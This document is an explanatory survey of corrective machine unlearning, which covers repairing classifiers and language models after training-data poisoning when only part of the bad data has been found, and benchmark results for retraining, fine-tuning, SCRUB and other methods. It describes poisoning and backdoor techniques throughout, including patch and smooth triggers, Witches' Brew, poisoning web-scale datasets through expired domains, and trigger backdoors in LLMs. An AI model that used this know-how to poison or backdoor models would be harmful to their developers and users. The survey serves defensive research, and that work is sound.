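# Corrective machine unlearning when only part of the poisoned data is identified

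## Repairing a trained model from an incomplete list of bad data

Corrective machine unlearning is the task of repairing a trained model when its developer learns that some of the training data was bad but can identify only part of the bad data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu et al., 2024) named and formally defined the task. Corrective unlearning is a branch of machine unlearning, an older field that studies how to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model, usually because someone has asked a company to delete their data.

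Most of the work is on image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list. To train one, a developer collects labeled images and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers mostly match the labels. Wrong labels change the parameters just as correct ones do. Each image slightly affects a great many parameters, so the developer can't remove its influence the way one deletes a row from a database.

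Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data to change how the resulting model behaves. It is feasible because developers gather so much of their data from the public web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods. An attacker can take over an expired domain that a dataset still points to and put new content there, so that later downloads differ from what the dataset's curators saw. An attacker can also edit a crowd-sourced site such as Wikipedia shortly before someone takes a snapshot of it for training.

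The amount of poison can be tiny. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Bad data also arises without an attacker, for instance when annotators misread their instructions, and the developer then faces much the same repair problem.

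### The manipulations

A taxonomy from the US standards institute (NIST, 2025) lists four classes of poisoning. Work on corrective unlearning studies two of them, backdoor and targeted poisoning, as well as plain mislabelling. Backdoor poisoning makes the model misbehave only on inputs that carry a trigger, while targeted poisoning makes it err on specific inputs the attacker chose in advance.

The patch trigger goes back to *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, who built a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a small sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on ordinary signs dropped by less than 1%, so a routine test would not have revealed the backdoor. Goel and colleagues use a simpler trigger. They turn 0.3% of an image's pixels white near the bottom right corner, about three pixels in a 32-by-32 image, and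 relabel the image as class zero. A model trained on enough of these images classifies any image with the white pixels as class zero.

In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) split images into low and high spatial frequencies, roughly the gradual shading and the sharp edges. They found that existing triggers, including patches, left strong high-frequency traces. A detector that looked for them caught 98.5% of the triggered images without knowing the attack. They then designed a trigger without these traces, called a frequency trigger or smooth trigger. It is a faint pattern spread over the whole image, and the attacker again changes the label to the target class.

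In both of these attacks the label is wrong, which a careful inspector could notice. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that leaves the labels correct. The attacker chooses one test image, say an otter that the attacker wants the model to call a dog. Training on the otter with the label "dog" would teach the model this error. The attack gets a similar effect by altering real pictures of dogs almost invisibly, so that training on them pushes the parameters in the same direction as training on the mislabelled otter would. The otter itself never enters the training set, and it needs no trigger at test time. Altering 0.1% of the training images was enough to compromise a standard network on ImageNet, a large image collection.

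Interclass confusion changes only the labels of training samples. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a test for unlearning methods, in which equal numbers of training samples from two classes have their labels swapped. The 2024 experiments swap the labels of half the cat samples and half the dog samples. Annotators following a bad guideline could make the same error by accident. For comparison, the 2022 paper also includes random mislabelling, which picks samples from the whole training set and gives each one a random wrong label.

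These manipulations differ in how much the corrupted samples resemble one another, which Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) call regularity in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*. Random mislabelling has low regularity because the samples have nothing in common. A shared trigger with a shared target label has high regularity, and interclass confusion lies between them. Regularity determines how far the damage spreads. A model can learn the link between a trigger and a label from a few examples and apply it to any new image with the trigger, whereas a randomly mislabelled truck mostly harms the model's prediction for that truck.

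### The formal problem

The usual test dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Suppose an attacker has put a patch on 500 of them (1%) and changed their labels. Goel and colleagues use the same proportion in their main poisoning experiment, and Li, Li and colleagues (2024) also poison 500 CIFAR-10 images in *Delta-Influence*.

Write $S_{tr}$ for the training data and $A$ for the training algorithm, so that the original model is $M_o = A(S_{tr})$. The manipulated set $S_m$ contains every training sample whose input or label someone corrupted, whether or not the developer knows of it; here it has 500 members. The identified set $S_f$ contains the manipulated samples that the developer has found and hands to the unlearning method. (Many papers call it the forget set or deletion set.) The retained set is everything else, $S_{tr} \setminus S_f$. If the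 developer has found 50 poisoned images, the retained set has 49,950 members and 450 of them are still poisoned. The discovery rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|},$$

which in this case is 50/500, or 0.1. The definition requires $S_f \subseteq S_m$, so it assumes that the developer has flagged no clean image by mistake. Goel and colleagues acknowledge false alarms as a further complication and leave them out.

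The last component is the affected domain $D_m$, the inputs on which the manipulation causes the model to make errors. For a trigger, it is every image that carries the trigger, including images that were not in the model's training data. For interclass confusion between cats and dogs, it is every image of a cat or a dog.

An unlearning algorithm $U$ takes the original model, the training data and the identified set, and returns a repaired model $M_u = U(M_o, S_{tr}, S_f)$. Two numbers measure the result. With $x$ an input, $y$ its correct label and $P$ the distribution of inputs and labels, corrected accuracy is

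$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{corr}}(U, \alpha) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\,M_u(x) = y \mid x \in D_m\,\right],$$

the share of affected inputs that the repaired model labels correctly. The second measure is the same quantity outside the affected domain:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{retain}}(U, \alpha) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\,M_u(x) = y \mid x \notin D_m\,\right].$$

The second measure is the model's utility, which is its accuracy on inputs that the manipulation did not affect. A method that removes the backdoor but leaves the model unable to recognise horses scores well on the first measure and badly on the second.

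Corrected accuracy is the share of attacked test inputs that the repaired model labels correctly. Many papers on poisoning instead report the poison success rate, the share of attacked test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. A low poison success rate can look like a successful defence even when the model is usually wrong. For example, a ten-class model that outputs random labels when the trigger is present gives the attacker's label only about 10% of the time, but it is wrong about 90% of the time. Schoepf and colleagues call the recovery of correct labels "healing", which means that the model must again classify a stop sign with a sticker on it as a stop sign.

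Goel and colleagues compare methods by how large $\alpha$ has to be before a method's corrected accuracy reaches a fixed fraction, say 0.9, of the best attainable value. They take that value to be the corrected accuracy of $A(S_{tr} \setminus S_m)$, the model retrained without any of the manipulated samples. Researchers can train this model because they planted the poison themselves, but a developer with an incomplete list can't, and so has no reference model to check a repair against.

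The affected domain can also be hard to identify. In a targeted attack such as Witches' Brew, it may be a single image that only the attacker knows. Other attacks aim to lower accuracy on all inputs, leaving no unaffected ones for measuring utility. Even when the domain is known, the result depends on which inputs from it are tested. In the 2024 experiments with the smallest amounts of interclass confusion, the models labelled unseen images of the two classes about as well as before, but still gave wrong answers on the mislabelled training images after unlearning.

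### How much a developer can expect to find

A developer might discover the problem by inspecting the data. Suppose a team draws 5,000 of the 50,000 images at random and recognises every poisoned image in the sample. Since 1% of the images are poisoned, the team can expect to find about 50 of the 500 poisoned images, so $\alpha$ is about 0.1. In about 95% of such audits, the count would fall between 37 and 63.

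A perfect audit of a random tenth of the data finds, on average, one tenth of the manipulated samples, however many there are. Reaching $\alpha = 0.8$ therefore requires inspecting about 40,000 images, at which point a team might as well inspect the remaining 10,000 and have the complete list. For web-scale data, even auditing a tenth is impractical. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' study was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so finding about 25 of its 250 poisoned documents by random inspection would require reading about 26 billion tokens.

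Real auditors also miss poisoned samples, and if they recognise only half of those they see, the discovery rate halves. They may recognise none if the attack uses correct labels and invisible alterations. Geiping and colleagues assume in their threat model that a human observer validates the entire training set, and the poisoned images still pass. Li and colleagues argue that an identified set cannot be taken for granted, since finding even one culpable training sample can be difficult or impossible. They start from a wrong output of the deployed model and trace it back to the data.

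Goel and colleagues also assume that $S_f$ is a uniform random sample of $S_m$, so every manipulated sample was equally likely to be identified. This assumption matters as much as the size of the identified set. A random audit justifies it, provided the auditors recognise every poisoned image they inspect. Each poisoned image then has the same chance of being found, and the 50 identified are a representative sample of the 500. If the attacker used two triggers in equal numbers, the 50 will very probably include plenty of both.

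A list of bad data that comes from a tip-off may not be representative. Goel and colleagues mention tip-offs among the ways developers learn of compromised data, but a tip usually concerns one source, such as a website, a contributor or an annotation firm. If a warning leads to 50 images from a single account, all 50 may carry one trigger while the other accounts used another. The discovery rate is 0.1 whether the 50 images come from this tip or from a random audit, but the tip's list contains much less information about the remaining bad data. The developer also can't estimate $\alpha$ from the tip, whereas a random audit that finds 50 bad images in 5,000 implies about 500 in the whole set. An imperfect audit falls somewhere between the two, because it is more likely to find conspicuous bad data. Results from uniformly drawn lists are therefore probably optimistic for a developer working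 from a tip.

### How the goal differs from unlearning for privacy

Most unlearning methods come from work on privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, and a company that has trained a model on that data may also need to remove its influence from the model. *Corrective Unlearning for Graph Neural Networks*, Kolipaka's thesis defence, compares this with the case of a developer who finds that a costly model is compromised. Both need an efficient way to edit a model after training, but the edit must achieve different things in each case.

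In the privacy case, the data is usually accurate and useful, but its owner wants it removed. The deletion requests define what to remove, so the list is complete. In the corrective case, the data is wrong, and the developer wants to undo the effect of the whole manipulated set but has identified only part of it.

Corrective unlearning also has a different standard of success from privacy unlearning. The standard for privacy is indistinguishability, which Goel and colleagues (2022) define as producing a distribution of models that cannot be told apart from the distribution produced by training on the remaining data alone. (They compare distributions because training involves chance and never gives quite the same model twice.) Some loss of accuracy is acceptable, since the model has lost good examples. Some privacy methods even push the model towards random answers on the deleted samples,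 which would be a failure in a repair. A corrective method should raise accuracy on the affected domain. It does not need to protect privacy, so it does not matter if an outsider can still work out that a particular poisoned image was in the training set.

Retraining from scratch without the deleted data is therefore ideal for privacy by definition, but it is ideal for repair only when $\alpha = 1$. When $\alpha$ is lower, the new model learns from the poison that remains in the retained set. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), a later paper mainly about privacy, also notes that a naively retrained model is not the gold standard in corrective unlearning. For privacy, the only objection to retraining is the time and compute it takes. In the experiments of Goel and colleagues, it took about 50 minutes, while the fastest alternative took less than two, and for a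 large model retraining can be impractical. Privacy research is thus largely a search for faster approximations to retraining.

### The families of methods

Developers who try to repair a model can choose among five broad approaches, most of which researchers first built for complete lists:

- Retraining discards the old model and trains a new one on the retained set.
- Fine-tuning continues to train the old model on the retained set, and relies on the tendency of neural networks to lose what they no longer practise.
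- Gradient ascent runs the usual training step backwards on the identified set, so that each update makes the recorded wrong labels less likely.
- Distillation trains the model to imitate the outputs of another network, for example an untrained one on the identified set and the original model on the retained set.
- Parameter editing looks for the parameters that matter unusually much to the identified set and shrinks them, without further training.

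Some methods combine these approaches. SCRUB, which appears in most comparisons, alternates between pushing the model away from its old answers on the identified set and distilling the original model on the retained set. The approaches also differ in how much they rely on the retained set. Retraining and fine-tuning use only the retained set, and distillation normally uses it to preserve accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 example, that means training on data that still contains 450 of the 500 poisoned images. Plain gradient ascent and parameter editing avoid this, but they have no training step on clean images to repair any other damage they cause.

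## Why retraining without the identified samples fails

A developer who has found 400 poisoned images can delete them and train a new model from scratch on the remaining data. This works if the attacker planted only those 400, but if the attacker planted 500, the new model will very probably have the same backdoor because it is trained on the other 100.

### How the trigger comes back

In the CIFAR-10 example with 500 poisoned images, finding 400 gives a discovery rate of 0.8. Removing those 400 leaves a retained set of 49,600 images, of which 100, about 0.2%, still have both the white patch and the attacker's label, class zero ("airplane").

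The new network starts from random parameters, so it has no trace of the old backdoor. With the settings Goel and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, it trains for 4,000 steps on batches of 512 images. An average batch contains one poisoned image, and each of the 100 poisoned images appears about 41 times during training.

Suppose the poisoned image in a batch shows a truck. The half-trained network predicts "truck" from the wheels and boxy outline, but the recorded label is "airplane", so the training step changes the parameters to make "airplane" more likely for this image. Weakening the link between wheels and trucks would help, but it would cause errors on thousands of correctly labelled trucks, and later steps would undo it. Strengthening the link between the patch and "airplane" reduces the error on all 100 images, because the patch looks the same and sits in the same place in each. No later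 step weakens this link, because no clean image has the patch.

The finished network therefore responds to the patch whatever else is in the picture, including in images that were not in the training data.

Deleting the 400 images made the patch rarer in the training data but added no evidence against the link between the patch and the label "airplane". Every patched image had that label before the deletion, and the remaining ones still do. The deleted images could have been used to teach the network that the patch is irrelevant to the label, but retraining only excludes them.

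### The 2024 benchmark

Goel and colleagues measured how much of the bad data a developer must find for each of several unlearning methods to work. Besides CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images divided into 100 classes, and PCam, a dataset of lymph node scans labeled by whether they contain metastatic tissue. They trained a small network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10 and a much larger one, WideResNet-28x10, on the other two.

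The main poisoning experiments used the white patch on 1% of the training images. The interclass confusion experiments swapped the labels of half the maple and half the oak images in CIFAR-100, again 1% of the data. In CIFAR-10, they swapped cat and dog labels, affecting 10% of the data because smaller amounts had no clear effect. The PCam experiments used only the patch.

The experiments covered discovery rates from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, with results averaged over three random seeds. The main scores come from test images that the models had not trained on. For SCRUB, eight settings were also tried at each discovery rate, and the best was chosen by a rule that weighs changed answers on the identified set against ordinary accuracy. Poor tuning is therefore an unlikely explanation for SCRUB's failures.

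Four of the five methods train on the retained set. The fifth, Selective Synaptic Dampening, only edits parameters. It removed the patch backdoor at a discovery rate of 0.1, but it also reduced the model's utility. The table shows how the other four use the two parts of the data. The last column gives the average change in clean accuracy on poisoned CIFAR-10 across all discovery rates, starting from 90.5%.

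| Method | On the identified set | On the retained set | Average time | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Nothing | Trains a new network on the recorded labels | 50 min | +0.75 points |
| Fine-tuning (CF) | Nothing | Trains the old network further on the recorded labels | 11 min | +0.97 points |
| Scrub | Pushes the network away from the original model's answers | Copies the original model's answers and trains on the recorded labels | 17 min | +0.69 points |
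| Bad Teacher | Copies an untrained network's answers | Copies the original model's answers | 33 min | +0.29 points |

### Retraining and fine-tuning

On the CIFAR datasets, retraining brought no improvement against the patch when the developer knew of fewer than 80% of the poisoned images. A developer who did seven times as much inspection to raise the discovery rate from 10% to 70% would have gained nothing from it. Goel and colleagues consider even 80% too little. When the developer knew of all the poisoned images, retraining was the best method.

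Ordinary testing would again miss the backdoor. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly after retraining, so the model would appear to have improved.

The benchmark abbreviates fine-tuning as CF, for "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency on which the method relies. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of the old network for 1,000 steps, about ten passes through the CIFAR data. The method works only if the patch is absent from those passes. At a discovery rate of 0.8, however, the network still trains on 100 patched images about ten times each. It already classifies them as "airplane", which matches the recorded label, so they produce almost no error, and training on them preserves the backdoor.

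The same problem affects systems that reduce the computation needed for exact retraining. Engineers can split the data into parts and train a separate model on each, so that after a deletion they retrain only the models whose data has changed. But the retrained models still learn from any poison that remains in their parts.

More computation therefore doesn't solve the problem, but more information about the poison might. The developer could use the identified images to search for the others before retraining. Goel and colleagues argue that the search's chance of success depends on the size of the identified set, the dimension of the data and how hard the manipulation is to recognise. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, and the identified set in their experiments may contain 500 images or far fewer. They cite results in learning theory suggesting that the search may be impossible when the set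 is small and the manipulation is hard to detect. Those results concern the hardest cases, and a white patch in a fixed corner is a much easier one.

### Scrub and Bad Teacher

Scrub and Bad Teacher actively use the identified set, which could give them an advantage over retraining. Scrub's forgetting step moves the network away from the original model's predictions on the identified images. If the original model classifies a patched truck as "airplane", this step makes "airplane" less likely, but it doesn't make "truck" more likely than "frog" or "ship" because the method has no access to the correct label.

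Scrub's other step trains the model on the retained set, both to copy the original model's answers and to match the recorded labels. For the patched images that the developer missed, both the original answer and the recorded label are "airplane", so this step strengthens the link that the forgetting step has just weakened. Goel and colleagues followed the recommendation of Scrub's designers and used the forgetting step only during the first 200 of 1,000 steps, which makes the problem worse because the remaining 800 steps train only on the contaminated retained set.

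Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, also attribute Scrub's failure to this alternation. They think the underlying cause is that privacy methods are designed to preserve the model's behaviour on all the data to be kept. When some of that data is poisoned, the methods preserve the backdoor too.

Scrub did somewhat better than fine-tuning against the patch, as expected, since it makes some use of the identified images. On CIFAR-10, however, it removed the backdoor well only at high discovery rates and with particular settings.

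Bad Teacher trains the model to match an untrained network (the "bad teacher") on the identified images and the original model on the retained set. The original model predicts "airplane" with high confidence for every patched image it has learned to misclassify. Matching those predictions on the undiscovered poisoned images in the retained set directly preserves the backdoor.

Even without that contamination, the untrained network's answers are essentially random, so most are wrong. Goel and colleagues say this is why Bad Teacher does poorly on both the patch and interclass confusion.

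### Why swapped labels respond to partial cleaning

Retraining behaves differently on interclass confusion, where the bad data consists of images with swapped labels. Its corrected accuracy rose steadily as the developer found more of these images.

The difference follows from what remains in the training data. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 cats. After the swap, 2,500 have the label "cat" and 2,500 have the label "dog", so the labels give no information about which of the two classes a cat belongs to. If the developer finds a share $\alpha$ of the swapped images and deletes them, the retained set has 2,500 correctly labelled cats and $2{,}500(1-\alpha)$ wrongly labelled ones. The share of remaining cats with the wrong label is

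$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2-\alpha},$$

and the same holds for dogs. The next table compares this share with the corresponding one for the patch, namely the share of remaining patched images that carry the attacker's label.

| Discovery rate | Patched images left (of 500) | Patched images with the attacker's label | Cats and dogs with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 450 | 100% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 250 | 100% | 33% |
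| 0.8 | 100 | 100% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 100% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 0 | none left | 0% |

Each cat image with a swapped label that the developer deletes shifts the balance towards the 2,500 correctly labeled cats. The harm depends on this balance because the model learns from both correct and incorrect labels for the same kind of image. With the patch, the model has no correct labels to learn from unless the attacker happened to patch an airplane. The harm from the patch therefore continues until too few patched images remain for the model to link the patch to the airplane label.

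Fine-tuning also did better on interclass confusion than on the patch. It outperformed Scrub on interclass confusion, probably because Scrub copies the original model, which confuses cats with dogs, while fine-tuning uses only the recorded labels. Scrub also lost 3.3 percentage points of accuracy on the other eight CIFAR-10 classes.

The gain is steady but slow. In the 2025 paper on REM, Schoepf and colleagues concluded from the same benchmark that no method handled interclass confusion satisfactorily with an incomplete list. In the earlier *Potion* paper, they explain this by arguing that a network has to memorise each mislabelled image individually, so the images have no common link that a method could remove. This explanation fits random mislabelling well but interclass confusion less well. In the experiments with half of each class swapped, the models also confused cats and dogs in photographs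 they had never trained on, which memorising individual images would not cause. They had learned a poor boundary between the two classes, and correcting it requires a clear majority of correct labels.

### The exception with two classes

PCam has only two labels, metastatic tissue present or absent. Retraining, fine-tuning and Bad Teacher again did poorly against the patch until the developer had found most of the poisoned images. Scrub did well when far fewer had been found, as Goel and colleagues had predicted.

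They reasoned that when there are two classes, knowing that one label is wrong also tells you the right one. Scrub's forgetting step moves the model away from the attacker's label on an identified scan, which necessarily moves it towards the correct label, even though the step isn't given that label. With ten classes, the same step leaves nine possible labels, and with 100 it leaves 99.

The result also helps to separate two explanations for Scrub's failure on CIFAR, that training on the contaminated retained set brings the trigger back and that the forgetting step has no correct label to move towards. Scrub succeeds on PCam, where the retained set is just as contaminated, so contamination alone doesn't guarantee failure, and the missing label probably accounts for much of the trouble on CIFAR. The comparison is imperfect because the datasets differ in other ways.

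The exception is useful in practice for two-class tasks such as screening scans or filtering spam, provided the attacker changed the label. If an identified scan already belonged to the attacker's class, training the model away from that label teaches it the wrong class.

### Smaller amounts of poison and later replications

The finding that 80% discovery is too little comes from experiments with 500 poisoned images. Goel and colleagues repeated them with 100 and 1,000 images (0.2% and 2% of the CIFAR data) and describe the results as consistent. However, their claim of failure up to 80% discovery covers only the experiments with 500 and 1,000 images.

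The smallest amount of poisoned data is likely to behave differently, because the number of poisoned images that remain probably matters more than the share the developer has found. At a discovery rate of 0.8, a developer facing 1,000 poisoned images leaves 200 behind, while one facing 100 leaves only 20, or about one image for every five batches. The language-model experiments described earlier support this, since 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size although their share of the data varied greatly.

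The figures in *Potion* support this reading. Schoepf and colleagues reran the CIFAR poisoning experiments with all three amounts and expressed corrected accuracy as a percentage of that of a model retrained without any poison. The poisoned models averaged 18% without repair. Retraining averaged 41% over the ten discovery rates, including almost exactly 100% when all the poisoned samples were identified. Without that case, its average works out at 34%.

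If the models with 500 and 1,000 poisoned images stayed at 18% up to a discovery rate of 0.8 and then recovered fully at 0.9, they would average about 27% over the nine incomplete lists. The models with 100 poisoned images would then have to average about 48% to bring the overall average up to 34%. So retraining with an incomplete list probably helps when the attacker has planted very little poison, though it is still far from a full repair.

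*Potion* also extends the test to another kind of network, the Vision Transformer, and to two further datasets: ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of it. Here Schoepf and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained network on the poisoned data. Besides the fixed patch, they used a faint sine wave laid over the whole image and a patch in a randomly chosen corner. They again poisoned 100, 500 or 1,000 images. The last column below is calculated from their averages by removing the result for the complete list, which is assumed to be 100%.

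| Dataset | Trigger | No repair | Retraining, all ten discovery rates | Retraining, incomplete lists only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Fixed patch | 18% | 41% | 34% |
| Imagenette | Fixed patch | 13% | 26% | 18% |
| Imagenette | Sine wave | 14% | 26% | 18% |
| Imagenette | Moving patch | 56% | 65% | 62% |
| ImageNet | Fixed patch | 11% | 40% | 33% |
| ImageNet | Sine wave | 44% | 65% | 61% |
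| ImageNet | Moving patch | 54% | 71% | 67% |

Retraining with an incomplete list falls well short of a full repair in every row. The scores for the moving patch look better mainly because the models had learned that trigger less reliably, so they already classified more than half of the triggered images correctly. The same applies to the sine wave on ImageNet.

With the fixed patch on Imagenette, retraining raised the average across 27 combinations of poison amount and incomplete list by about five points. Full recovery in only one or two combinations would produce a rise of that size. Six combinations leave 50 or fewer poisoned images in the data, so a few dozen must usually have been enough to bring the trigger back. However, a few dozen images make up a larger share of Imagenette than of ImageNet, which is a much larger dataset.

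*Potion* also covers the case in which the developer has found only one poisoned image. On CIFAR, retraining without that image scored 19%, compared with 18% for no repair.

In 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto reran the benchmark's methods for *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*. On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, the older methods again often struggled at low discovery rates. But on poisoned CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher, which had done poorly in 2024, did better than the researchers' own method, RELOAD. The 2026 paper measures corrected accuracy on the manipulated data itself, while the main 2024 scores come from unseen test images. That difference probably doesn't explain the reversal, because Goel and colleagues also scored the manipulated training images and found similar trends across methods.

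The other result comes from *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, which reports that RELOAD reaches high corrected accuracy on CIFAR-10 even at a discovery rate of 0.1, with 90 of the 100 poisoned images still in the data. RELOAD takes one training step away from the identified images, resets the parameters most closely tied to them, and then fine-tunes on the retained set until the model stops improving. That fine-tuning would be expected to bring the trigger back, but if the result holds up, training on a contaminated retained set does not always restore the backdoor, at least when the amount of poison is small.

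## Why fast unlearning can fail even with a complete list

A repair can fail because the developer missed some of the poisoned samples. Even when the developer has found them all, a fast method may not undo what the model learned from them. Retraining from scratch without them does remove the manipulation, so a faster method should be judged by how close it comes to the retrained model.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods, giving each the full list of poisoned samples. No method matched retraining against every attack.

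### The models, the attacks and the budget

For images, they trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data), with 750, 1,000 or 1,250 of the 50,000 images poisoned. For text, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, for ten epochs on 25,000 film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Each unlearning method could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training, which meant ten epochs for the image model and one for the language model. They consider this limit generous, because a tenth of the computation used to train a large modern model is still a great deal.

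Pawelczyk and colleagues used four kinds of poison, including indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy on all inputs. The attacker finds parameters with which the model performs badly, then alters the poisoned images until their gradients cancel those of the clean images at those parameters, so that training tends to settle there. The researchers put no limit on how much the attacker could alter each image, which they concede may be unrealistic. Their targeted attack on the image model, Witches' Brew, makes the model misclassify one chosen image. For the language model, they planted a backdoor by changing the labels of the 355 training reviews that contain the word "Disney".

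The researchers designed the fourth attack, Gaussian poisoning, for measurement. It adds random noise to some training images and leaves the labels correct. Each image gets its own noise pattern, so the patterns share nothing the model could learn, and the model's accuracy hardly changes. The researchers keep a copy of every pattern and later check whether the model still carries a trace of it.

To check one image, they take the clean original and compute the gradient $g$ of the model's error with respect to the pixels, which is the direction of change that would raise the error fastest. They then compare it with the noise $\xi$ that they had added to that image:

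$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi\rangle}{\sigma\,\lVert g\rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model never trained on $\xi$, then $g$ and $\xi$ are independent and $I$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Training on the noisy image shifts the mean. The likely reason is that training reduces the error on the noisy image, so moving from the clean image towards the noisy one now lowers the error, and the product becomes negative on average.

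In one example with 750 poisoned images, the mean was −0.346 after training and −0.234 after unlearning, compared with 0.013 for noise not used in training. Chance alone would typically move a mean over 750 images by about 0.04, so the unlearned model clearly still depended on the noise it was trained on.

The test used to compare methods sets a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise patterns, then counts how many of the real ones it flags. After perfect unlearning, it would also flag 1% of the real patterns. In the poisoned image model it flagged 2.8%, or about 21 images in 750 instead of seven or eight. The trace is too faint to identify most individual images but measurable across the whole set.

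The usual check on unlearning is a membership inference attack, which uses the model's error on an image to guess whether the image was in the training set. Most of the methods did well on a standard version of this check, but the noise test detected remaining influence after every method. The standard check is a poor guide here because it could barely identify the poisoned images even before unlearning.

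### Results by attack

The table gives the published figures for the image model. The two columns for indiscriminate poisoning show test accuracy, and the Gaussian columns are for 750 poisoned images.

| Method | Indiscriminate, 750 images | Indiscriminate, 1,250 images | Gaussian, noise patterns flagged | Gaussian, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.7% | 69.6% | 2.8% | not given |
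| Retraining | 89.2% | 89.2% | 1% (ideal) | 89.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 87.7% | 86.7% | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last three layers | 71.2% | 63.8% | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| Retraining the last three layers | 49.9% | 43.3% | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| Fine-tuning with added noise | 10% | 10% | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| NegGrad+ (fine-tuning plus gradient ascent) | 10% | 10% | 2.4% | 85.0% |
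| Scrub | 85.5% | 84.2% | not given | not given |

Plain fine-tuning worked fairly well against indiscriminate poisoning, recovering about 80% of the lost accuracy with 750 poisoned images and 87% with 1,250. Scrub recovered about half and three-quarters, respectively. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that Scrub "completely fails" against this attack, which their own figures contradict. Methods that changed only the last three layers made the model worse than doing nothing, and three methods reduced it to guessing. Fine-tuning with added noise reached only 10% accuracy, which is surprising because it kept 87% in the Gaussian experiment. The low result may be due to a poor choice of settings.

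Plain fine-tuning had no measurable effect against Gaussian poisoning, and Selective Synaptic Dampening left much of the poison's influence in place at every setting tested. Fine-tuning with added noise came closest to the ideal but lowered accuracy by a few points.

Witches' Brew was harder to remove than indiscriminate poisoning. Fine-tuning preserved accuracy on ordinary images but did little or nothing to stop the attack. Gradient ascent weakened the attack but reduced accuracy by well over ten points. These results rest on few cases, because the attack had succeeded on only about 30% of the 100 target images, and the rest could not be used to test unlearning.

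On GPT-2, none of the tested methods removed the "Disney" backdoor. The Gaussian results for this model are less clear because the trace was already weak before unlearning. With a threshold that flags 10% of fresh noise, the test flagged 11.9% of the real patterns then and 11.7% after Scrub.

Some of these failures matter more than others to a developer who wants to repair a model. The Gaussian noise does no visible harm, so a model that retains a trace of it fails a privacy test but may still work well. A model that still misclassifies the attacker's chosen image, or still responds to "Disney", needs further repair.

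### How far and in which direction poison moves the parameters

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. First, they propose that poison moves the parameters much further than the same number of ordinary samples would, so a method limited to a tenth of the original computation runs out of steps before it can move them back.

To test this, they trained a logistic regression on the features that a clean ResNet-18 computes for CIFAR-10 images. This classifier has a single best solution for any dataset, so the distance between the solutions with and without certain samples is well defined. Removing 384 poisoned samples moved the solution much further than removing 384 random clean ones, for both indiscriminate and targeted poison. The fine-tuning results also fit this explanation. With 750 images of indiscriminate poison, accuracy was 83.7% after two epochs and 87.7% after ten.

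Their other explanation is direction: poison may move the parameters in a direction that training on clean data neither causes nor corrects. Linear regression shows how this can happen. For a sample with input $x$ and target $y$, a model with weights $w$ has the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(w\cdot x - y)^2$, whose gradient is

$$(w\cdot x - y)\,x.$$

Each training step therefore moves the weights along the input $x$. If a coordinate is zero in every clean input, training on clean inputs never changes the weight for that coordinate. The white patch is similar, since no clean image contains it.

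The experiment used 10,000 synthetic samples with 1,000 coordinates each, where only the first 50 coordinates varied appreciably, and added 1,000 poisoned samples. The gradients on clean data were nearly perpendicular to the change needed to undo the poison. The paper concludes that a complete repair has to include training steps that use the poisoned samples.

The evidence for distance is stronger than the evidence for direction, though neither experiment examined a full neural network. The researchers built the linear regression dataset with 950 almost empty coordinates, which gives poison plenty of room to move the weights where clean data can't correct them. Poison may have less room in a network trained on photographs. The experiment also used indiscriminate poison, the only attack that fine-tuning on clean data largely repaired in the real network. Direction is a more natural explanation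 for the attacks that survived fine-tuning, but the researchers did not test it on those attacks.

### Other attacks favour other methods

In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared more methods on two cruder attacks, again with every poisoned sample identified. They also used a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. For the backdoor, they added a 4-by-4-pixel patch to 5,000 images and relabelled them as class zero. For label flipping, they paired the ten classes and swapped labels within each pair, on 2,500 or 5,000 images in total. They used the settings recommended by each method's designers.

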